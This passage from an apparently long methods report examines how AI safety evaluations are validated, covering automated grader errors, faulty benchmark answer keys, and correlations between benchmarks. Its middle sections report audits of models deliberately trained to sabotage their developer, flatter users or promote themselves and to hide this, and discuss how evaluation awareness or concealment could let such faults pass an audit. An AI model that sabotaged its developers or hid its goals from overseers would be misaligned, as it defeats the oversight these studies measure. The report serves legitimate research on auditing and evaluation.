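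Statisticians disagree about which method to recommend. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as efficient as the best possible method that makes no further assumptions. Lee and colleagues reply that these methods become biased when unsafe replies are more common in the labelled set than in the test, while the correction formula stays unbiased as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

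Both are right, but about different situations. If a laboratory labels a fresh random sample from the model it is testing, the requirement for prediction-powered inference holds by design, and that method is the better choice. If it reuses old labels, it must make an assumption about the grader. For example, applying A's 2.7-point adjustment to B would give 3.3%, whereas the formula gives 1.3%. Fiedler's results show that the formula's own assumption can be risky, so a fresh sample is safer whenever the laboratory is able to label one.

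### How many human labels can a grader save?

The table suggests that an automated grader may save little human work. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula, given unlimited grader labels, beats using the same human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, it does so only when the true unsafe rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 90%, the range narrows to between 17% and 83%. Many safety benchmarks report unsafe rates well below the lower limits of these ranges.

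They also tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although the stronger ones came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a grader is accurate enough depends on how hard the grading is.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on every unbiased method of this kind, including the tuned one. The limit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the grader's labels and the true ones. Even with unlimited grader labels, the grader can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²). If the grader agrees with the truth less often than the tested model behaves correctly, *ρ*² cannot exceed one half, so the grader can at most double that number.

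A well-behaved model easily meets that condition. Model B is safe in 98.7% of replies, while the grader agrees with people on about 94.8% of them. For model B, *ρ*² is only 0.13, so 300 human labels would be worth about 345 even if the grader labelled a million replies. For model A, *ρ*² is 0.45 and the same 300 labels would be worth about 546. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely saved more than half of the human labels, and did so only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

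A high rate of agreement with people is weak evidence that a grader's scores are accurate. A grader that agrees with people on 95% of replies can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 5 points. If it errs in opposite directions on two models, it could rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 10 points.

### Audits of safety graders

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two jailbreak benchmarks published in 2024, each came with a reusable automated grader. HarmBench's grader is a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned to classify whether a response carries out a harmful request. StrongREJECT's grader scores how specific and convincing a response is, as well as whether the model refused, because earlier graders had counted vague or useless answers as successful attacks.

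Anyone who reuses a grader relies on a calibration that someone else carried out on other responses. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four such graders (HarmBench's grader, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) by comparing their error rates on a baseline dataset, on versions of it in different styles, and on responses altered specifically to fool a grader. It reports missed unsafe responses and false alarms separately, whereas an overall accuracy figure would combine them.

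The separation matters for the correction. Suppose a new version of model A writes the same content in a different style, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The grader would then flag 10.1% of replies instead of 12%, and a laboratory using the old calibration would report that the unsafe rate had dropped from 9.3% to 6.8%, although the true rate had not changed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined larger changes. It compared graders with human labels on responses to jailbreak attacks, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The graders' performance fell close to that level, and adjusting the threshold for calling a response harmful did not fix it. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike the graders' training data, and each model has its own way of writing.

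When a grader performs at chance level, sensitivity plus specificity equals 1 and *J* is zero, so the correction formula divides by zero and collecting more grader labels doesn't help. This is strong evidence against reusing a grader on unfamiliar attacks without new human labels. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, where the replies look more like those in the graders' training data.

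Graders also detect some kinds of harm more reliably than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that evaluations may therefore catch obvious harms, such as explicit violence, more often than subtle ones, such as propaganda. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a method that can use different error rates for different groups of responses. A laboratory could calibrate its grader separately for each category of harm, though 300 human labels spread evenly over ten categories would leave only 30 for each.

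### Graders in other languages

Two benchmarks for South Asian languages give some evidence of how well graders agree with people outside English. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o had labelled the same responses, and its average Cohen's kappa with the annotators was 0.64. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", kappa rose to 0.67. They conclude that many of the disagreements come from borderline cases, but a rise of 0.03 is modest support for that.

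*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports higher agreement on simple safe-or-unsafe labels, at 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Agreement was lower on its more detailed scale. The two studies used different graders, responses and categories, so the gap doesn't show that either grader is better.

A laboratory cannot work out from either kappa how to correct a score. If 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, one grader might miss 30 of them and raise no false alarms, while another might catch all 100 but also flag 40 safe responses. Both graders have a kappa of 0.81, but the measured unsafe rate is 7% with the first and 14% with the second. Publishing the full two-by-two table would let readers see which errors a grader makes.

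*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested models for safety in several languages. Each participant had people review the responses in its own language and judge how well a language model had graded them. The participants concluded that such a grader is promising as a baseline, but that people still need to check its grades, especially for subtle harms and contradictory replies, such as a warning followed by the harmful content.

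Local annotators are more likely to notice an insult or threat that a translation hides, but using different annotators for each language makes the languages hard to compare. If agreement is lower in one language, either the grader is worse in that language or the local annotators are stricter. Having bilingual annotators from two institutes label some of the same responses would help to show which.

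For a later exercise on AI agents, in English and eight other languages, the institutes used two graders instead of one and again had people check the labels. They also translated the graders' instructions into the language of each task to see whether this affected the grading, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Comparing two graders is useful mainly for finding replies on which they disagree, and it can't reveal a mistake that both make.

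### When more than one label is defensible

All the methods so far treat the human label as the truth. But the psychiatrists in the previous section showed that people can understand a question and still answer it differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the usual check can select the wrong grader when this happens.

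When raters must choose one label, they may have to pick "safe" or "unsafe" for a borderline reply even though they consider both reasonable. People and graders may choose differently in such cases, and a laboratory will count this as an error by the grader even though both labels were defensible.

Suppose a validation set contains 120 clearly safe replies, 40 clearly unsafe ones and 40 borderline ones that most people, when forced to choose, call safe. The first grader labels every clear case correctly but calls the borderline replies unsafe. The second labels all the clearly safe and borderline replies safe, but also 20 of the clearly unsafe ones. The first grader agrees with the majority label on 160 of the 200 replies (80%) and the second on 180 (90%). The usual check compares these agreement rates, so it would select the second grader even though it misses half of the clearly unsafe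 replies.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to tick every label they consider reasonable, or at least adding a "maybe" option with instructions for using it. Evaluators can then judge a grader by how they plan to use it. If the grader will block replies, they measure how often its decisions match people's. If it will estimate an unsafe rate, they measure how far its estimate is from the rate based on people's labels. In both cases they have to make a policy decision about what share of people must find a reply unsafe before it counts as unsafe.

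In an early experiment, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The grader chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their own approach. They later extended the study to 11 rating tasks and nine models, and the largest gap was 31%. Both figures are worst cases, so the typical gap is smaller, and both are measured by the standard that Guerdan and colleagues propose. On questions with clear answers, such as whether a reply contains a working crisis number, the two approaches should lead to the same choice of grader.

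Better labels would also improve the corrections described earlier. Prediction-powered inference moves the grader's result towards the human one, so it reproduces any arbitrary choices the raters had to make.

### Graders from the same developer

Developers often use one of their own models to grade another. In 2026, for example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to score how well its successor, Opus 4.8, followed the company's written principles. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit the older model's biases, and it tested whether the grader gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. This test for favouritism cannot detect mistakes that both models make because they learned from similar data.

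Suppose a developer's models all tend to tell callers that crisis lines are always confidential, which is often untrue. A new model makes this claim in 4% of replies and has other serious faults in another 5.3%, so its true unsafe rate is 9.3%. The grader catches 80% of the other faults but marks the confidentiality claim as correct. It would flag 8.8% of replies, including some safe ones, and the usual correction, based on an older calibration, would give an unsafe rate of 5.1%. Human labels on a random sample of the new model's replies would expose the problem if the raters know the confidentiality rules.

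A grader is not always lenient toward a model from the same developer. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 graded Gemma 3, another Google model, and its raw labels placed Gemma 3 well behind Qwen, although Gemma 3 was ahead. Mistral's grader made almost the same mistake. One test is not enough to establish how common leniency is, but it shows that a grader from another company still needs calibration.

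A grader can also mark a model down for being right where the grader is wrong. Suppose a grader would answer 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets those 84 and five others right, and a second gets those 84 and ten others right. If the grader's answers serve as the key, the first model scores 95 and the second scores 90, because each additional correct answer counts as an error. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever every tested model gets right all the questions that the grader gets right. Real models don't meet this condition so neatly, but the ranking still changed a great deal when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark ten leading models on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which Llama 3 70B is 79% accurate.

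### Cheaper and more consistent than people?

Defenders of automated graders can point out that people are an imperfect standard, since they get tired and differ in strictness. People also cost more. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) puts the cost of a language model grader orders of magnitude below that of a human annotator. An automated grader can also apply the same instructions to every reply, which makes it attractive for tracking a model from month to month.

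Automated graders can be less consistent than they appear. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* notes that their verdicts vary between runs and between paraphrases of the same material. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how often graders contradict their own earlier ratings on several text-generation tasks, and suggest that graders can still be useful if evaluators follow proper guidelines. The developer of a commercial grader may also replace the underlying model, and the laboratory must then recalibrate the grader.

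A consistent grader makes consistent errors, which do not cancel as those of strict and lenient raters partly do in a panel. A laboratory can measure a steady bias and remove it, but this takes outside evidence. If a grader compares pairs of answers and always picks the longer one, its comparisons alone cannot show whether the longer answers are better or merely longer. To check for this bias, the laboratory can collect some trusted human labels, or show the grader the same content in different presentations and see whether its verdict changes.

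As a rough illustration, suppose that in the running example a human label costs £2 and a grader's label costs 1p, so grading 2,000 replies costs £20. With the tuned method and 300 existing human labels, the grader's labels add as much information about model A as 190 more human labels, which would cost about £390. For model B, they add as much as 40 more human labels, which would cost about £80. The grader saves money in both cases, but its 2,000 labels replace far fewer than 2,000 human labels.

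Graders are often more useful for finding unsafe replies than for counting them. If people read the 240 replies from model A that the grader flagged, they would find about 149 unsafe ones, compared with about 22 in a random 240. About 37 more would remain among the 1,760 replies the grader passed, and people would also have to read some of those to learn what the grader misses.

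## Known answers and planted faults

The corrections in the previous section all rely on people's judgement, but some questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A laboratory can dial the crisis number a chatbot gives, run a program a model has written, or check a calculation by computer. It can also train a fault into a model and see whether the laboratory's safety tests find it. These methods are the closest equivalent to checking a scale with a certified weight, but the reference can still be wrong.

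### Errors in answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of programming ability based on real bug reports. The model receives the report and the code, and its fix counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden tests. To build the benchmark, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500 and released them in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

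In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

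OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the true share would be higher if the filter missed any broken ones.

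FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The number of known errors in a benchmark depends on how hard people have looked for them, and Epoch AI's cautious estimate was too low by a factor of about four.

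Faulty answer keys often make models look less capable than they are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath, while their ranking stayed similar. When developers use tests of ability to decide how dangerous a model might be, as OpenAI does with its coding tests, a test that rejects correct answers may lead them to apply weaker safeguards than the model needs.

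Other faults raise scores. Some SWE-bench Pro tests accept incomplete fixes, and human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by material about them in its training data. A reader therefore cannot correct a score simply by adding back the share of broken items.

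### How the choice of items affects an audit

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or about 16%. The audit does not show how many faults those 362 contain.

A wrong answer in the key makes good and bad models alike fail, so faults accumulate among the items that models fail most. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used independent human relabelling to check the test images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, and found that 67% had the wrong label. Faults also accumulate when researchers build a harder benchmark by keeping the items that current models fail. In ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, 32% of the images taken from the ImageNet dataset had no correct label among the accepted answers.

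Auditors can use this pattern to save work, provided they also check some items that look sound. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged suspect answer keys using a statistical model of abilities and items, related to the one Keller and colleagues used. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. At these rates, if the method flagged 50 items out of 1,000, auditors who checked only those 50 would find about 41 bad labels and miss about 29 among the other 950.

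### Why label errors matter most near the ceiling

Suppose a share *e* of items have keys that mark every answer wrong, and a model truly fails a share *f* of the others. Its measured failure rate is then

*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table shows the effect of faulty keys on 5% of items.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of measured failures due to faulty keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
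| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 72% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |

The faulty keys hardly matter for a weak model, but they hide most of the difference between the two best models. One of these fails twice as often as the other, yet their measured failure rates are 6.9% and 6.0%. Many safety benchmarks measure failure rates this low, because well-behaved models give few unsafe replies.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. On most of the benchmarks it examined, label errors accounted for more than half of models' failures. After cleaning the labels, the study still found real failures, including kinds of question that leading models consistently got wrong. A developer who assumes, as some researchers had, that all the remaining failures on such benchmarks are label errors would miss these.

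A faulty safety label can also make a model worse. If the self-harm benchmark wrongly labels the pupil's question about a poet's suicide as a crisis message, a chatbot loses a mark for answering it sensibly. A developer who trains the model to recover that mark teaches it to refuse harmless questions.

### Audits of safety labels

Several groups have checked the labels in safety datasets, but none of their audits is as convincing as those for code and mathematics. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety classifiers. They agreed with 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the share of harmful prompts rose by only about 3 percentage points. The study counted annotators' "uncertain" judgements as plain "safe" or "harmful", so some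 of these disagreements concern borderline prompts.

Developers of guard models, which screen messages for harmful content, have also run audits, two of which had contrasting results. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases where its own model reported a policy violation despite the dataset's label, and changed a label only when three people unanimously agreed with the model. It reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 of its model's apparent errors. Reviewers sided with the model in 77% of cases where it had called a message safe and the benchmark had called it harmful, but in only 3% of cases where it had flagged a message labelled safe.

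*CourtGuard* found many harmful items labelled safe, whereas *HaloGuard 1.0* found mainly safe items labelled harmful. The audits used different data, which may explain part of the difference. Each developer also benefited from its own audit, because every changed label turned one of its model's errors into a correct answer. *CourtGuard*'s reviewers judged the text by policies from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, so some labels they counted as wrong may have been correct under the dataset's own definition of harm.

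A fairer audit would draw items at random, hide the guard model's verdict from the reviewers and give them the dataset's own definition. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, at least checked every item before release. Its five reviewers changed few safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which suggests that automated filtering had already removed many obvious errors. But filtering alone could not guarantee that more detailed labels, such as the type of risk, were good enough for release. All five reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, so outsiders might find more errors.

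Some labels are wrong under any definition. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found responses in JailbreakBench, a benchmark of jailbreak attempts, that explicitly refused a request but were labelled "no refusal". It examined only four disputed items from that benchmark, too few to estimate an error rate.

### Planting a fault

Researchers can't use an answer key to check whether a model has a hidden tendency, such as flattering users or working against its developer, but they can create known cases by training the tendency into some copies of a model. They then give these and some unaltered copies to an auditor who doesn't know which are which. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of altered copies that the auditor identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered copies that the auditor wrongly flags.

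Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 behaviours, including inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and promoting itself. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

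The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%, while adding some other tools lowered it.

These averages describe a particular mix of faults. The agent with ordinary conversation found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. More runs would measure these rates more precisely but would not show how the agent performs on a behaviour outside the 14 tested. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none.

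Other exercises had higher success rates. In an earlier game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent built for the company's assessment of Claude 4 found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations at once.

Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of the audit that it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used five versions of an internal Claude model. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it, and the other two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the same settings as a real audit. A researcher who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits then had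 two hours to classify the models.

He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, and he identified the other two by reading individual conversations. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably reveal a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They do not extend it to concealed or subtle sabotage, which they expect to be harder to find.

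### How much a good record proves

An auditor who finds all of a few planted faults may still have a modest detection rate. If the true rate is *d*, the chance of finding all of *n* independent faults is *dⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound for *d*. For 10 faults, the bound is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. The next table applies this method to the exercises above, with an exact binomial calculation where the auditor missed some faults.

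| Exercise | Faults found | Lower bound for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audit, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 2% |
| Anthropic's audit, agent and researcher | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Anthropic's 2025 agent | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Invented example | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Invented example | 59 of 59 | 95% |

A laboratory that wanted to show a detection rate of at least 95% would therefore have to plant 59 faults and find every one. The bounds also depend on the planted faults being a random sample of the faults that matter. If the 59 were variations on three themes, they would provide much less information than 59 independent faults, just as five paraphrases of one test message provide less than five separate messages.

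The same limit applies to false alarms. Clearing two benign models out of two is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. An exercise needs plenty of benign models as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect detection rate by accusing every model.

### What a clean result leaves

A developer usually wants to know how likely a fault is after an audit has found nothing. Suppose the chance of a fault was *r* beforehand and the audit never raises a false alarm. The chance that remains is

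*r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *rd*).

If *r* is 5% and the detection rate is 60%, the chance that a model that passed the audit has a fault is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.97, or 2.1%. In 1,000 such models, 50 would have a fault and the audit would find 30, leaving 20 faulty models among the 970 that passed. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance falls to 0.26%.

| Detection rate | Remaining chance, if 5% before | Remaining chance, if 50% before |
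|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3.2% | 39% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 74% | 1.3% | 21% |
| 95% | 0.26% | 4.8% |

At a detection rate of 60%, a clean result cuts a 5% risk by little more than half. The right-hand column also shows how much the answer depends on the starting estimate, which developers have not measured directly. If the audit did raise false alarms, say for 10% of sound models, only 24% of alarms would point to a real fault with the same detection rate and starting risk, so the developer would have to investigate each one further.

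### Anthropic's case and METR's doubts

Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement in a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report considers whether the model might act on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, sets out the company's four general reasons for thinking the risk very low:

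- Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to acquire dangerous, coherent goals of their own.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals. It included simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of real use and outside tests.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
- Limits on the model's abilities, together with security and monitoring, would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

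The claim about training is, in effect, that a fault was unlikely to begin with, and the claim about hiding is that the assessment was likely to detect one. Limited abilities would offer some protection even if the assessment had missed a fault, so Anthropic's conclusion does not rest on the assessment alone.

METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about the assessment's sensitivity. METR thought evaluation awareness could weaken the results. It also noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and reasoned that it might have missed other, perhaps more serious, faults.

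METR also criticised the evidence on the model's abilities, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Five employees first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers when the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

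A reviewer can consistently accept a developer's conclusion while doubting its detection rate. If the starting risk were 0.5%, even an audit with a 60% detection rate would leave only 0.2%. METR also relied on other evidence, and was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR does not give its own estimate of the detection rate, so its review is a reason to measure the rate, not evidence that it is low. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though METR reports that its only change for Anthropic was to reword one minor point.

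### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Programmers have long planted bugs in software to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 natural ones, the program probably began with about 40 natural bugs and still has about 10. The estimate is right only if natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. Using planted faults to judge an alignment assessment relies on the same assumption.

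Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had narrowly finetuned and found signs of that training in the models' internal activity. A fault that arose gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a concentrated trace, which Sheshadri and colleagues mention as a limitation of *AuditBench*. An auditor in a game also expects to find something, so may search harder than in a routine audit.

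Other features of these exercises make detection harder. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to admit their behaviour, but a model with a natural fault might not be. In Anthropic's exercise, even the benign models behaved worse than the company's released models, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues say that all three saboteurs would have been trivial to spot by their scores if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones.

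*AuditBench* gives direct evidence that the way a fault is planted affects how often audit tools find it. All four training combinations used the same 14 behaviours, yet the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which combination, if any, produces faults like those of future models. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing audit tools on models altered in many different ways. A developer that reports a detection rate should also state how it planted the faults, and give both the average rate and the lowest rate for any planting method.

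Real faults can also be used to estimate how many faults an assessment detects. Suppose outside testers find ten faults in a released model, and the developer's assessment had already found six of them independently. The detection rate for faults of that kind is then about 60%. METR used similar reasoning in its remarks about missed misbehaviour, but did not calculate a rate. This method avoids artificial faults, but it counts only the faults that outsiders found, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

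## Comparing benchmarks with one another

Most safety benchmarks have no verified answers to check them against, and nobody can plant every fault that matters to see whether a benchmark detects it. A laboratory can still compare benchmarks with one another, much as Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If two benchmarks both measure how reliably chatbots refuse harmful requests, they should rank the same chatbots in a similar order.

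### Traits and methods

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that a test correlates less strongly with tests of other things. If a shyness questionnaire ranked people exactly as a vocabulary test did, the questionnaire would probably be measuring how well they read.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put both checks into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and calculates the correlation between every pair of results. The invented example below has two traits, refusal of harmful requests and truthfulness, and two methods, multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions marked by a language model.

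| | Refusal, multiple-choice | Refusal, open-ended | Truthfulness, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, open-ended | 0.30 | | |
| Truthfulness, multiple-choice | 0.65 | 0.10 | |
| Truthfulness, open-ended | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The two refusal tests correlate at only 0.30, and the two truthfulness tests at 0.35. The two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.65 even though they are meant to measure different traits, so the scores depend more on the method than on the trait. A laboratory that ran only the multiple-choice tests might conclude that truthful chatbots are also good at refusing.

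### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

AI benchmarks rarely fit such a design, because their developers don't build every test in every format. There is also no benchmark of proven validity to compare the others with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal", based mainly on how its developers had described it. For every pair of benchmarks, they then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of the models. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

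The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range, too small a gap to rank models by. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

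Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label usually ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label often did not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising harmful text), many correlations were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a different model look less biased by choosing another bias benchmark.

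Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bad construction, since a concept such as bias may have several parts. Their labels are also broad, and narrower ones might have produced stronger agreement. "Safety detection", for example, covers both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset".

Among the capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they did with one another, so there was little evidence that the two labels describe different abilities.

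Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones (average correlation −0.42). The correlation was weaker among models released from October 2024 onwards (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51). Developers may have become better at training models to tell the two kinds of request apart, though each group contains fewer than 30 models.

### How much of the agreement comes from the method?

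Some bias benchmarks have separate versions for race and gender, which allows a comparison close to Campbell and Fiske's. If these benchmarks measured gender bias itself, two different gender benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race versions of one benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that correlations within a benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between different benchmarks about the same group.

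They also examined scoring formats, using the benchmarks labelled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared label and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. When they distinguished three formats, both mattered, with coefficients of 0.14 for the label and 0.28 for the format. When they only separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.53 and the label coefficient fell to −0.06.

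Desai and colleagues conclude that shared use of a language model grader predicts similarity better than a shared concept does. The evidence is weaker than the coefficients suggest, because format and concept label nearly coincide in this comparison. Every benchmark with a language model grader is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, uses another format. That benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests, as expected if format mattered. But the large format coefficient may also reflect the strong correlations between reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, which have different labels and no language model grader. A better test would score the same harmful requests in several formats. The results did not depend on one particular grader, since replacing it with another on four benchmarks changed little.

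### A bias test that follows reasoning

BBQ, the social bias test that Gringras used in two answer formats, is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a new model. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only one reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A typical item reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are "Not answerable", "John" and "Maria", and the correct answer is "Not answerable" because nothing in the passage shows who is strong.

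A model may answer "John" because it associates strength with men, or because it misreads the question and guesses. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 such questions wrong. The first gives the stereotyped answer all 20 times, while the second gives it ten times and the opposite answer ten times. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first shows a bias. BBQ also has a bias score that accounts for the direction of the errors, but developers more often report accuracy.

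To test whether BBQ accuracy belongs with bias or reasoning, Desai and colleagues calculated its average correlation with each group of benchmarks, ignoring the sign, and subtracted the bias figure from the reasoning figure. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so models' ranking on BBQ resembles their ranking on reasoning tests more than their ranking on bias tests. They checked the method on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. The difference was −0.52 or lower for each capability label they tried, which places OR-Bench firmly with the other over-refusal benchmarks.

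BBQ may still measure bias despite its result. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any of them might correlate better with something else than with the others. More capable models might also really be less prone to stereotypes. But the ambiguous item shows how poor reasoning can lower the score, which is good evidence against treating accuracy as a measure of bias alone.

### Scores that follow general ability

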